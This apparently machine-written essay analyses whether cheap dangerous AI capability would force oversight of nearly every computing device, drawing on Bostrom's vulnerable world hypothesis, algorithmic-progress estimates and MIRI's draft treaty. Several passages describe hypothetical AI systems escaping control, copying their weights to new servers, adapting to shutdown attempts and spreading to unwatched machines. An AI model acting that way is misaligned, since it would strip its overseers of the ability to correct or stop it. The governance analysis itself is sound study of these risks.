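# Why cheap dangerous capability would require near-total coverage of computing devices

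## The argument and its premises

Governments and researchers mostly plan to control dangerous artificial intelligence through hardware. Building a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a large building that uses a lot of power, and a state can find such a building, inspect it and shut it down. A much-discussed argument starts from the possibility that dangerous AI will not always need this much hardware. If someone could use an ordinary computer to build or run an AI system able to cause a catastrophe, then preventing the catastrophe by overseeing computers would require overseeing nearly all of them, including those in homes and offices.

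The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the reasoning its general form, for any technology destructive and easy enough to use, in his vulnerable world hypothesis. For AI, Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes the limiting case. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, and he writes that if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through its computing hardware would likely become infeasible. In steps, the argument runs:

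1. The computation needed for a catastrophic capability falls until one common device can supply it.
2. One successful use is enough to cause the catastrophe.
3. Someone with access will try, out of malice or through carelessness.
4. Oversight stops only the uses that it covers.

Therefore oversight must cover nearly every capable device.

Coverage is the share of capable computing devices that somebody oversees well enough to stop a forbidden use, and leakage is the rest. If a billion devices are capable, 99 percent coverage leaves ten million without that oversight. Strictly, the premises imply that coverage must include every device. The word "nearly" allows for the chance that a few missed devices never reach anyone who would misuse them. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that nothing other than oversight of computing would prevent an attempt from ending in disaster.

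### How fast the computation falls

Training is the computation that produces a model by adjusting billions of numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it predicts its data well. Inference is the computation that runs the trained model each time somebody gives it a task. Engineers measure both in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and describe a training run by its total FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation for this total, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (small pieces of text). Training a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest runs have now likely exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

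Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Peter Barnett notes that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single hard disk. Open weights are parameters that a developer has published, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of open weights as international and irreversible, and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

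A catastrophic capability could reach ordinary machines in two ways. Someone might train a dangerous model from scratch on a small machine. Or a large developer might train the model and its weights might get out through publication or theft, so that a small machine only has to run it. The second route needs less hardware and would probably become possible earlier, though a model with a terabyte of weights still needs a small cluster rather than a laptop.

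Algorithmic progress makes the training route more feasible by reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Cheaper hardware lowers the cost further. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Each year more people can afford a given capability, which they call the access effect. The same improvements also let the biggest spenders do more with their budgets, so they tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. AlphaFold, a protein-structure predictor, is one exception because it took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and similar biological design tools could matter for weapons.

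Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction in required computation per year, but the lowest and highest estimates measure different things. The low figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who gathered results for more than 200 language models on standard text-prediction tests between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a statistical model relating a language model's error to its size, data and date. They found that the computation needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months, which is a factor of roughly three a year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes later refinements that make it better at solving problems.

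The high figure, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes those refinements. The analysis scores models by their average on ten widely used benchmarks, then measures how quickly the least training computation needed to reach each score fell over time. The weighted average of these rates is about 60× a year, and the median is 16×. The rates range from about 2× at one score to nearly 30,000× at another. In the discussion under the full text, a critic argued that two inefficient giant models had driven the result. A rerun without them gave a weighted average of 44× and a median of 16×, and the critic withdrew the charge but still preferred the median. The post forecasts 20× over the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the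 research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who also worked on the low estimate, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives a personal best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

The faster the compute requirement falls, the less time anyone has to prepare. Suppose a capability first appears in a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a good home graphics card can supply 10²¹ FLOP in a year of continuous work. The requirement must then fall by a factor of 100,000 before the card can meet it in a year. That would take ten and a half years if the requirement fell by 3× a year, five years at 10×, and a little under three years at 60×.

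That sum assumes that algorithmic progress helps small machines as much as large ones, which is doubtful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known innovations from a small model one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Together with others from the literature, these innovations accounted for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest seems to have come from a couple of changes whose benefit grows with computation, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. However, the researchers' own runs were tiny, and Anson Ho points out that they extrapolate across five orders of magnitude.

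The record of small models is evidence against this. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The training computation needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. At the frontier, however, the amount of computation explained 80 to 90 percent of performance.

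These findings can both be right. Gundlach and colleagues tested mainly designs and training recipes, while a small developer can also use better data, including text that a larger model has written. Anson Ho thinks better data may account for most of the measured progress. If so, cheap models are partly a by-product of expensive ones, and costs would fall more slowly if developers stopped making expensive models. But a limit on large runs might instead make costs fall faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models algorithmic gains that stall without more computation, but adds that researchers under a long-term constraint might develop algorithms that make ever better use of small runs. All these rates concern text prediction and benchmark scores, and the cost of a capability for catastrophe may fall faster or more slowly.

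### The weakest link

If one successful use is enough, the average standard of oversight matters much less than its worst point. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer sorted public goods by how individual contributions combine, and Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the categories with a walled city. If the wall's strength depends on all the builders' combined work, protection depends on the sum of their efforts. If the wall varies in height and the enemy comes over the lowest stretch, protection depends on the minimum, which makes it a weakest-link problem. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, protection depends on the maximum.

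On the argument's premises, supervising computing devices is a weakest-link problem, like securing the street door of a block of flats. If nineteen tenants lock the door every night but the twentieth props it open for a delivery, anyone can get into the stairwell. Similarly, better supervision of a data centre that inspectors already watch does nothing about an unwatched machine across town. For attackers, the outcome depends on their most successful attempt, so one success is enough even after a thousand failures.

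In Varian's analysis of weakest-link systems, nobody gains by taking more care than the least careful participant, so effort settles at or below the level preferred by the participant with the least reason to take care. If some participants find care more burdensome than others, the system also becomes less reliable as it grows, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who finds it very burdensome. If participants are all alike, the size of the group makes no difference. States would face the same incentives, because strictly controlling its own computers makes a state little safer while a neighbour leaves its own uncontrolled. The analogy is limited because Varian's results describe participants who all want the system to work, whereas the argument about AI also concerns people who want it to fail.

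### Misuse and loss of control

People apply the argument to two dangers that are easy to confuse, misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a capable system to cause destruction, for example to help design a pathogen. For loss of control, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control does not require malice, since a hobbyist could cause it by running a powerful model without precautions.

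This changes how plausible it is that someone will try. Misuse requires people who want mass destruction and have the competence to pursue it, and such people are presumably rare. For loss of control, curiosity or commercial hurry is enough, and both are common. But a careless operator causes a catastrophe only if the system is disposed to do harm once it escapes control and can keep operating when people try to stop it. Peter Barnett describes systems that could acquire computing resources, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. He adds that some of these might spread widely but be far from capable of large-scale harm.

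In a case of misuse, overseers need to reach the machine the misuser is working on. An escaped system, however, could move to any unwatched machine within its reach, so gaps in coverage matter after the first failure as well as before it. Peter Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a harmful successor. By that definition, a model on an ordinary computer could be catastrophically dangerous even if it only helped with the research and the successor ran elsewhere.

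### Why oversight starts with data centres

Current proposals focus on large installations because those are the ones a government can realistically control. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that big clusters can be detected by their size and power use, and that the computation they perform is easy to measure. An authority can also deny a user physical chips much more easily than data, algorithms or a finished model. A handful of companies dominate key steps in chip production, and most AI chips, weighted by performance, are still in relatively few large data centres. Sastry and colleagues advise excluding small-scale computing from such controls to guard against harms such as intrusion on privacy.

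The usual regulatory tool is a compute threshold, an amount of computation or a size of chip cluster above which a rule applies. Proposed treaties would forbid training above such a threshold. As algorithms improve, regulators must keep lowering it. If a dangerous training run needs only a tenth as much computation next year, a threshold set just below this year's requirement will no longer cover it. Each reduction brings in smaller clusters and more owners, and if this continues for long enough, the rule will cover equipment that people keep at home.

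There are three broad responses to this argument. The first is to accept the conclusion and extend oversight to almost every capable machine. The second is to keep the capability from becoming so cheap, by restricting large training runs, research that makes them more efficient, and the release of dangerous weights. The third is to let the capability spread and focus on defences, so that a single successful use would no longer be catastrophic.

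## The case that oversight must reach almost every machine

People who think oversight must reach almost every machine argue for it mainly by elimination. They ask what else would stop a person who could cause mass destruction with common equipment, and conclude that the usual remedies fail. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) examines those remedies for technology in general. Two writers on AI, who disagree about policy, have since applied similar reasoning to computers.

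### Easy nukes

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can uninvent it. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, because it has not been especially careful about what it invents.

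His main illustration, "easy nukes", changes one fact of history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to produce. Partly for that reason, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have had one. He imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

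In this version Szilard cannot keep the secret for long. To persuade his colleagues not to publish, he has to explain the danger, which spreads the idea. If the government closes the physics departments, the dismissed physicists will wonder why, and some will work it out. Scientists abroad will discover the method independently. The government could try to remove the ingredients by banning glass and seizing batteries, but broken glass would still lie everywhere and some people would have hidden their batteries. People would then start destroying cities for revenge, for ransom, or to see what would happen. In the outcome Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and give up electricity and glass, while the authorities enforce the ban with paid informants, house raids, constant digital monitoring and summary executions. In the pessimistic one, societies break into factions that fight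 civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The story is invented, but Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) gives some reasons not to rule out such a technology. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, even though he had taught physics and chemistry and knew weapons well. Nielsen also calculates that the electricity equivalent to a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. The main obstacle is producing the fissile material, and nobody could have known beforehand how hard that would be.

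Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for methods that are simple, immensely destructive and almost impossible to govern. He argues that their absence from nature is limited evidence that none exist, because natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas someone who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. This argument does not show that any such recipe exists.

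### How easy, and how destructive

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." This condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 percent of people strongly disapprove of the act. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual," would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

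He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He chose a threshold below extinction because a disaster of this size would be enough to make many opponents of surveillance reconsider.

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The easier the technology is to use, the less destructive each use has to be to count, and the reverse. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Well-funded terrorists would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts that this would count. If the same team could instead produce a pathogen in a year that kills billions after a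 single release, it would count, even though the work is no easier. Bostrom calls this case "moderately easy bio-doom" and thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. He points out that both Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and Al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons.

Easy nukes qualify for a different reason. One bomb destroys one city, and a single person could hardly deliver hundreds of them without getting caught, but hundreds of people might each destroy at least one city. The case for near-total oversight could therefore hold even if a single use were terrible but survivable, provided that enough people would try. Overseers could then miss a few attempts as long as successes stayed rare, whereas they could not miss any attempt at bio-doom.

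Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would try to cause mass destruction whatever the threatened punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. He cites no count or survey for this figure. He argues that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting mass destruction, from ideology, revenge, delusion or curiosity, so among billions of people, many will want it.

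Wide access makes at least one attempt likely, even if each person is very unlikely to make one. If each of *n* people with access has an independent chance *p* of making an attempt, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If we guess that *p* is one in a million, that chance is 63 percent for a million people and 99.995 percent for ten million. Even if that guess were a thousand times too high, we would still expect about eight people to make an attempt if everyone in the world had access. But the formula covers only attempts, and an incompetent person's attempt may fail.

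### Why narrower remedies fall short

Bostrom thinks several narrower remedies are worth having. His claim is that they cannot deal with Type-1 vulnerabilities in general.

Secrecy fails because other people rediscover what the first discoverer hides. He regards censorship as a stopgap at best. AI developers would have to keep both their training methods and their model weights secret. Others could rediscover the methods, and anyone who obtained the weights would have the finished model.

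Restricting materials works well when they are scarce and have few other uses, as with enriched uranium. It fails when they are already everywhere or too much of the economy needs them, as with glass. The most powerful AI chips are still closer to uranium because their production is so concentrated, while ordinary computers are closer to glass. As the computation needed for a dangerous capability falls, the equipment needed shifts from those chips to ordinary computers, and restricting it becomes less effective.

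Deterrence influences people who want to avoid punishment. If a technology is destructive enough, deterrence is inadequate even if the police catch every offender, because the apocalyptic residual will accept the punishment and the damage is already done. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly concludes that in a world with broad access to advanced AI, mutual assured destruction would not apply and each offensive technology would require an actual defense. Nuclear deterrence has relied on a few governments that know who their enemies are and have a great deal to lose. Deterrence also works poorly on careless people, who see no reason to expect a disaster and therefore don't fear the penalty.

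If one person can devastate civilization, changing people's motives will prevent catastrophe only if it leaves no one willing to cause it. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual," the group of people who would cause such destruction, would reduce the overall risk by far less than half. He thinks screening the people who work with a technology could help in its early years, when only specialists in certain laboratories can operate it. Such screening would delay misuse, but it becomes less useful once the technique is easy enough for outsiders.

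Caution has a similar limit, because a developer who holds back cannot stop the next one. Bostrom thinks halting technological development altogether is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing particularly dangerous lines of work and speeding up protective ones, but this only delays the problem if destruction keeps its advantage over protection.

The remaining option is policing that can intercept almost anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction, in every country. A state that refused to adopt it, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would leave everyone else exposed, so Bostrom says global governance must also be strong enough to make every state comply. His surveillance scheme would watch people rather than their machines, though it would capture what they typed.

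He also argues that governments could not safely wait for proof of the danger. A reliable system would take many years to build, and the warning might be very short. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon the next. Governments might then need the system within days or even hours. This is uncomfortable for anyone persuaded by the rest of the argument, because governments would have to build the system before anybody had shown that the danger was real.

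Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but says it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He offers it as one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and declines to judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them. He suggests starting with partial measures in the fields that look most dangerous, such as equipment tracking and background checks on staff in some biology laboratories.

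### From bombs to computers

Biotechnology is Bostrom's leading real-world candidate for a Type-1 vulnerability. When he discusses AI as a danger, he mostly describes a different problem, in which rival states or developers have strong incentives to take risks. Other writers connected cheap AI to total oversight.

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that oversight would have to reach almost every machine. He gave this as a reason to oppose a long pause, meaning legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

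Matthew Barnett started from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of the computation a human brain performs. He inferred that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which equals a thousand trillion operations a second for about 32 years. That much computation cost on the order of $1 million in 2023. Because the brain runs on 12 watts and weighs 1.4 kilograms, Barnett also thought a trained system might be small enough for consumer devices. He saw little reason to treat the brain as a lower limit on cost, since evolution did not select it for being cheap to make in an industrial economy.

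He then argued that controls on hardware would become less effective over time. The price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban raised the price of hardware by 1,000 percent, continued progress might cancel the increase within about a decade. Algorithms were improving even faster. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whom he cited, found that the computation needed for a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. Small groups and individual researchers produce much of this algorithmic progress, so stopping it would mean monitoring and suppressing what people ordinarily regard as free speech.

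Governments would also have a strong reason to cheat. Matthew Barnett expected that a country that broke the pause and built advanced AI could become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have not eliminated tax havens, where the reward for defecting is much smaller. He concluded that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he acknowledged that this was uncertain.

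His figures are out of date. The largest training runs have since passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times his estimate for human-level AI, so developers are far from limiting themselves to the brain's compute budget. Later estimates put algorithmic progress in language models at 3× to 60× a year, compared with the figure of about 2.5× he used for vision models, which supports his argument. But his hardware calculation assumes that chips would keep improving at the old rate under a ban meant to stop that improvement, and a ban severe enough to raise prices elevenfold would probably slow it.

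His estimate is also far more than a single home computer could supply in a year. A graphics card that supplies 10²¹ FLOP a year would need a thousand years to reach 10²⁴. For one card to finish in a year, the requirement would have to fall another thousandfold, which would take a little over six years at 3× a year or three years at 10×. The brain is evidence only that 10²⁴ FLOP can be enough. Taken alone, the comparison therefore supports oversight of anyone who can assemble a thousand cards, and of machines that can run a finished model, but it does not show that someone could train one on a single card.

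Matthew Barnett objected to the pause because it could lead to a police state. He agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state if the catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he thought the arguments for expecting one were too abstract. He cited GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which seemed to him to understand and act on most of the nuances of human morality. He preferred measures such as requiring licences to deploy powerful systems and making AI companies carry liability insurance.

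In the discussion below the essay, a commenter argued that calling for a pause hardly makes totalitarian rule more likely, because people and states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted such rule. Matthew Barnett answered that totalitarian government has been common in modern history and that about a quarter of humanity already lives under closed autocracies. The commenter may well be right about the danger of tyranny, but the argument is worrying for anyone who relies on the pause for safety, because it implies that governments will abandon the pause when keeping it becomes very burdensome.

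The emphasis on wealth also raises the estimate of how many people would try. Bostrom's one in a million, the "apocalyptic residual", are people who want destruction or do not mind it. Far more people want to become rich. If Matthew Barnett is right about the incentives but wrong to doubt the danger, many of the people who cause trouble will be ordinary and ambitious, and the case for overseeing nearly every capable machine is stronger than if the apocalyptic residual were the only threat.

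### A trained model cannot be recalled

Small machines could matter sooner, as soon as anyone has trained a dangerous model, for a reason Peter Barnett gave in August 2026. A government that finds such a model can order the developer to delete it, but cannot then prove to other governments that no copy survives. Training a leading model already spreads copies of the weights over many chips, and the developer saves many checkpoints, or snapshots, along the way. Tamper-proof logs would not prove that the weights are gone, because somebody might recover them by measuring physical signals from the hardware, which the developer could do far more easily than an outsider. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem.

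The developer may have deleted every copy of the weights, but without proof, states that distrust each other have to allow for a surviving one. At a minimum, they would want to monitor how the developer uses its chips and watch for attempts to move the weights out. Even then, someone might have taken a copy before the monitoring began. If the weights had reached only a small group, the authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further, though they would struggle to confirm it. Peter Barnett thinks that once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, it could become effectively impossible to prevent their use on small unmonitored clusters.

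Controlling training doesn't stop people from running a model that already exists, so overseers would have to control inference. They could look for forbidden work, such as weapons development or AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models. Either way, they would have to supervise even small clusters, because running a model takes so few chips. Peter Barnett thinks this might be prohibitively difficult. It could also become harder over time. If the escaped model can do AI research, people who run it unobserved may discover how to train its successors with less computing power, which would let smaller machines do the training.

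The problem would be worse still if the model could keep itself running without human help. Peter Barnett cites a report from RAND, an American research institute, that explores shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics on the ground with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He thinks even these measures might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

If a dangerous model needs a small cluster to run, near-total coverage would mean overseeing nearly all clusters of that size. It would extend to home computers only if the model became much smaller or home computers became much more powerful.

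Peter Barnett is less hopeful than Bostrom about the limiting case, in which a single home graphics card is enough for training. Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of present technology could plausibly contain a considerable part of the Type-1 range, and that future technology will contain more. Barnett thinks near-total oversight would be necessary by the time one card is enough, but that control through hardware will probably have failed by then. He therefore wants governments to preserve their ability to restrain training before anyone reaches that point.

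### Whether the conclusion follows

The inference is valid. If the premises hold and oversight is the only protection, a catastrophe follows whenever someone who will attempt one gets a capable device that nobody oversees. To prevent this, overseers must keep every such person from getting an unwatched capable device.

The case for covering nearly every device also depends on nobody being able to identify reliably, in advance, who will cause harm. If the authorities could identify these people, they would only have to watch a few thousand suspects and the machines those suspects could reach. But would-be attackers hide their plans, careless hobbyists have no harmful plans to detect, and computers are easy to borrow, steal or buy second-hand.

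Even a valid argument that near-total oversight is necessary to prevent a catastrophe is not a recommendation to adopt it. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, restates Bostrom's reasoning as numbered premises and points out that recommending worldwide surveillance requires another premise, that surveillance is the best way to reduce the risk. Similarly, someone may accept that only near-total oversight of computers would prevent the catastrophe and still judge it worse than the risk, or impossible to achieve. This is why Matthew Barnett can use much the same reasoning to argue against a long pause.

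Anyone who denies that near-total oversight is necessary has to deny one of the premises, and critics dispute different ones. Those who would restrict large training runs and the release of weights dispute that the capability has to become cheap. The forum post raises a similar objection to Bostrom, whose hypothesis applies only if technological development continues. Development is partly a matter of choice, and slowing one dangerous line of research means giving up much less than stopping all development.

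Other critics doubt that one machine is enough to cause a disaster. A computer can supply a design for a weapon, but somebody may still need a laboratory, materials and months of practical work. Nielsen adds that whether a recipe for ruin exists depends on circumstances as well as on the laws of physics. For instance, whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems can already respond to it. Because people can change some of these circumstances, some critics would let the capability spread and build defences against it. They reject the unstated assumption that only oversight can stop an attempt from becoming a disaster. Bostrom also allows for defences, since on his account a vulnerability ends once protection becomes reasonably affordable.

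The premise that someone will try is also open to dispute. *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* separates groups that use violence to get something, with whom a government may be able to bargain, from groups that want destruction for its own sake. The second kind is much smaller and probably less competent. The post also notes that terrible acts already look fairly feasible yet rarely happen. Either they are harder than they look, or the people who want them are less capable than feared, or existing prevention works better than most people suppose. This is fair evidence about the present but weaker evidence about a future in which an AI system supplies the competence. It also concerns malice, so it does little to reassure anyone who worries mainly about carelessness. If few attempts are likely, however, overseers can miss some machines and still probably prevent a disaster, and the dispute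 is then about how many machines they can miss.

Finally, oversight may affect uses that it does not cover. A person who cannot tell whether a machine is monitored may decide not to misuse it, and a seller of laboratory supplies may notice an order that computer monitoring would not have caught. Advocates of partial measures rely on effects like these.

The separate disputes reflect a more general difference in outlook. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its own extinction nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. Many positions lie between the two, and he considers the choice among them a crux in arguments about existential risk from both AI and biology. He implicitly believed in the friendly world for most of his life. Taking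 the other possibility seriously has made him doubt that open and aggressive basic research should continue forever, though he has not settled on what should replace it.

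## The case for keeping the capability out of reach of ordinary machines

The argument for near-total coverage holds only if the amount of computation needed for a catastrophic capability falls until a common device can supply it. That requires people to discover better training methods and design better chips, and governments could try to stop them. If governments succeeded, a dangerous system would still need a large cluster of specialised chips. Inspectors would have to find nearly every such cluster, but they could ignore the computers in people's homes.

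Bostrom argues for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He points out that even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, the order matters, because a defence can only prevent harm if it arrives in time. Supporters of restraint therefore only have to show that AI can stay expensive, not forever, but long enough for people to develop defences.

### The draft agreement

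MIRI has published a draft treaty for such a delay, with a commentary on each article. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its technical body's decisions.

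States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that each run used only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training, which includes any further training of models that existed before the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them have open weights. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using these models, but think governments can prevent heavy modification.

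Scher and colleagues deliberately set the main limit below the amount of computation developers already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that they considered close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The largest runs have used more than a hundred times the limit. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they chose a limit low enough that they expect no danger from current algorithms, with some margin for better ones.

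The agreement also restricts who may hold many chips, to stop people from training in secret. If a set of co-located or closely networked chips had more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, its owner would have 120 days to place it in a declared facility, where inspectors would monitor it. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Governments would also track new AI chips from the factory onwards.

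The figure of 16 is a compromise. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, which they consider long enough to make a secret run somewhat impractical. But by the same calculation the cluster would reach 10²³ FLOP in about ten weeks, so anyone with 16 chips and a downloaded model could break the post-training limit.

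Scher and colleagues accept that the machines they want to control need near-total coverage. Some critics suggest tracking only newly made chips, since these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Their plan makes near-total coverage more achievable by keeping the number of capable machines small.

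Such an agreement would have to be nearly global. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for the full agreement, and propose reaching it in stages.

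### Why the limits would keep falling

Without restrictions on research, governments would have to keep tightening these limits, as with any compute threshold. Scher and colleagues note that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the largest cluster that governments can leave unmonitored must shrink by the same factor. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and about two after two years, and after three years a single H100 would exceed it. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers once these became dangerous, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

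That calculation keeps the safety margin constant. We can also calculate how long the margin would last if governments left the limit unchanged. Suppose a dangerous model needs a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, and that training achieves 40 percent of an H100's peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In a year, 16 H100s would then perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, 2,500 times too little. A single H100 would fall short by a factor of 40,000, and a home graphics card that supplies 10²¹ FLOP a year by a factor of 500,000. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a gap of *G* closes after ln *G* / ln *r* years.

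| Hardware, running for one year | Gap today | Years to close at 3× a year | At 10× | At 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2,500-fold | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| One H100 | 40,000-fold | 9.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Home graphics card | 500,000-fold | 11.9 | 5.7 | 3.2 |

The starting figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is an assumption, because nobody knows how much computation a catastrophic capability requires. The example also assumes that progress is steady, that it helps small clusters as much as large ones, and that chips do not improve. The results depend much more on the rate of progress than on the starting figure. If the true requirement were ten times higher, every time in the 3× column would be only about two years longer.

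To keep this model beyond the reach of 16 H100s for 30 years, governments would have to use research restrictions to hold algorithmic progress to about 1.3× a year. The compute required would then halve about every two years and eight months, instead of about every eight months. Governments would have to cut the pace of progress by about three-quarters if it would otherwise run at 3× a year, or by almost nine-tenths if it would otherwise run at 10×.

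The ban on large training runs might achieve part of this by itself, if cheap models are partly a by-product of expensive ones. But Peter Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

### Restricting the research

The agreement would restrict work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chip manufacturing and more efficient chip designs. It would also restrict methods for training one model across many sites, because someone could use them to combine small clusters that are each legal. The technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. States could not fund, host, teach or publish the prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain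 legal.

Scher and colleagues would enforce these rules mainly by tracking people. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier development. Each state would have an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work, monitor where they now work, and place auditors in some organisations.

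Controls on research have precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private researcher, though the constitutionality of this remains unresolved. An international centre founded in 1994 took the gentler approach of keeping former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows a measure is politically possible but does not guarantee that it would work for AI.

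The estimate of 5,000 covers people who build leading models now, and many others might be able to find an improvement. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues admit that a project to develop a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Peter Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state that keeps inspectors out of its classified laboratories cannot prove to its rivals that it has no secret programme. And if AI systems could do the research themselves, tracking human researchers would help much less.

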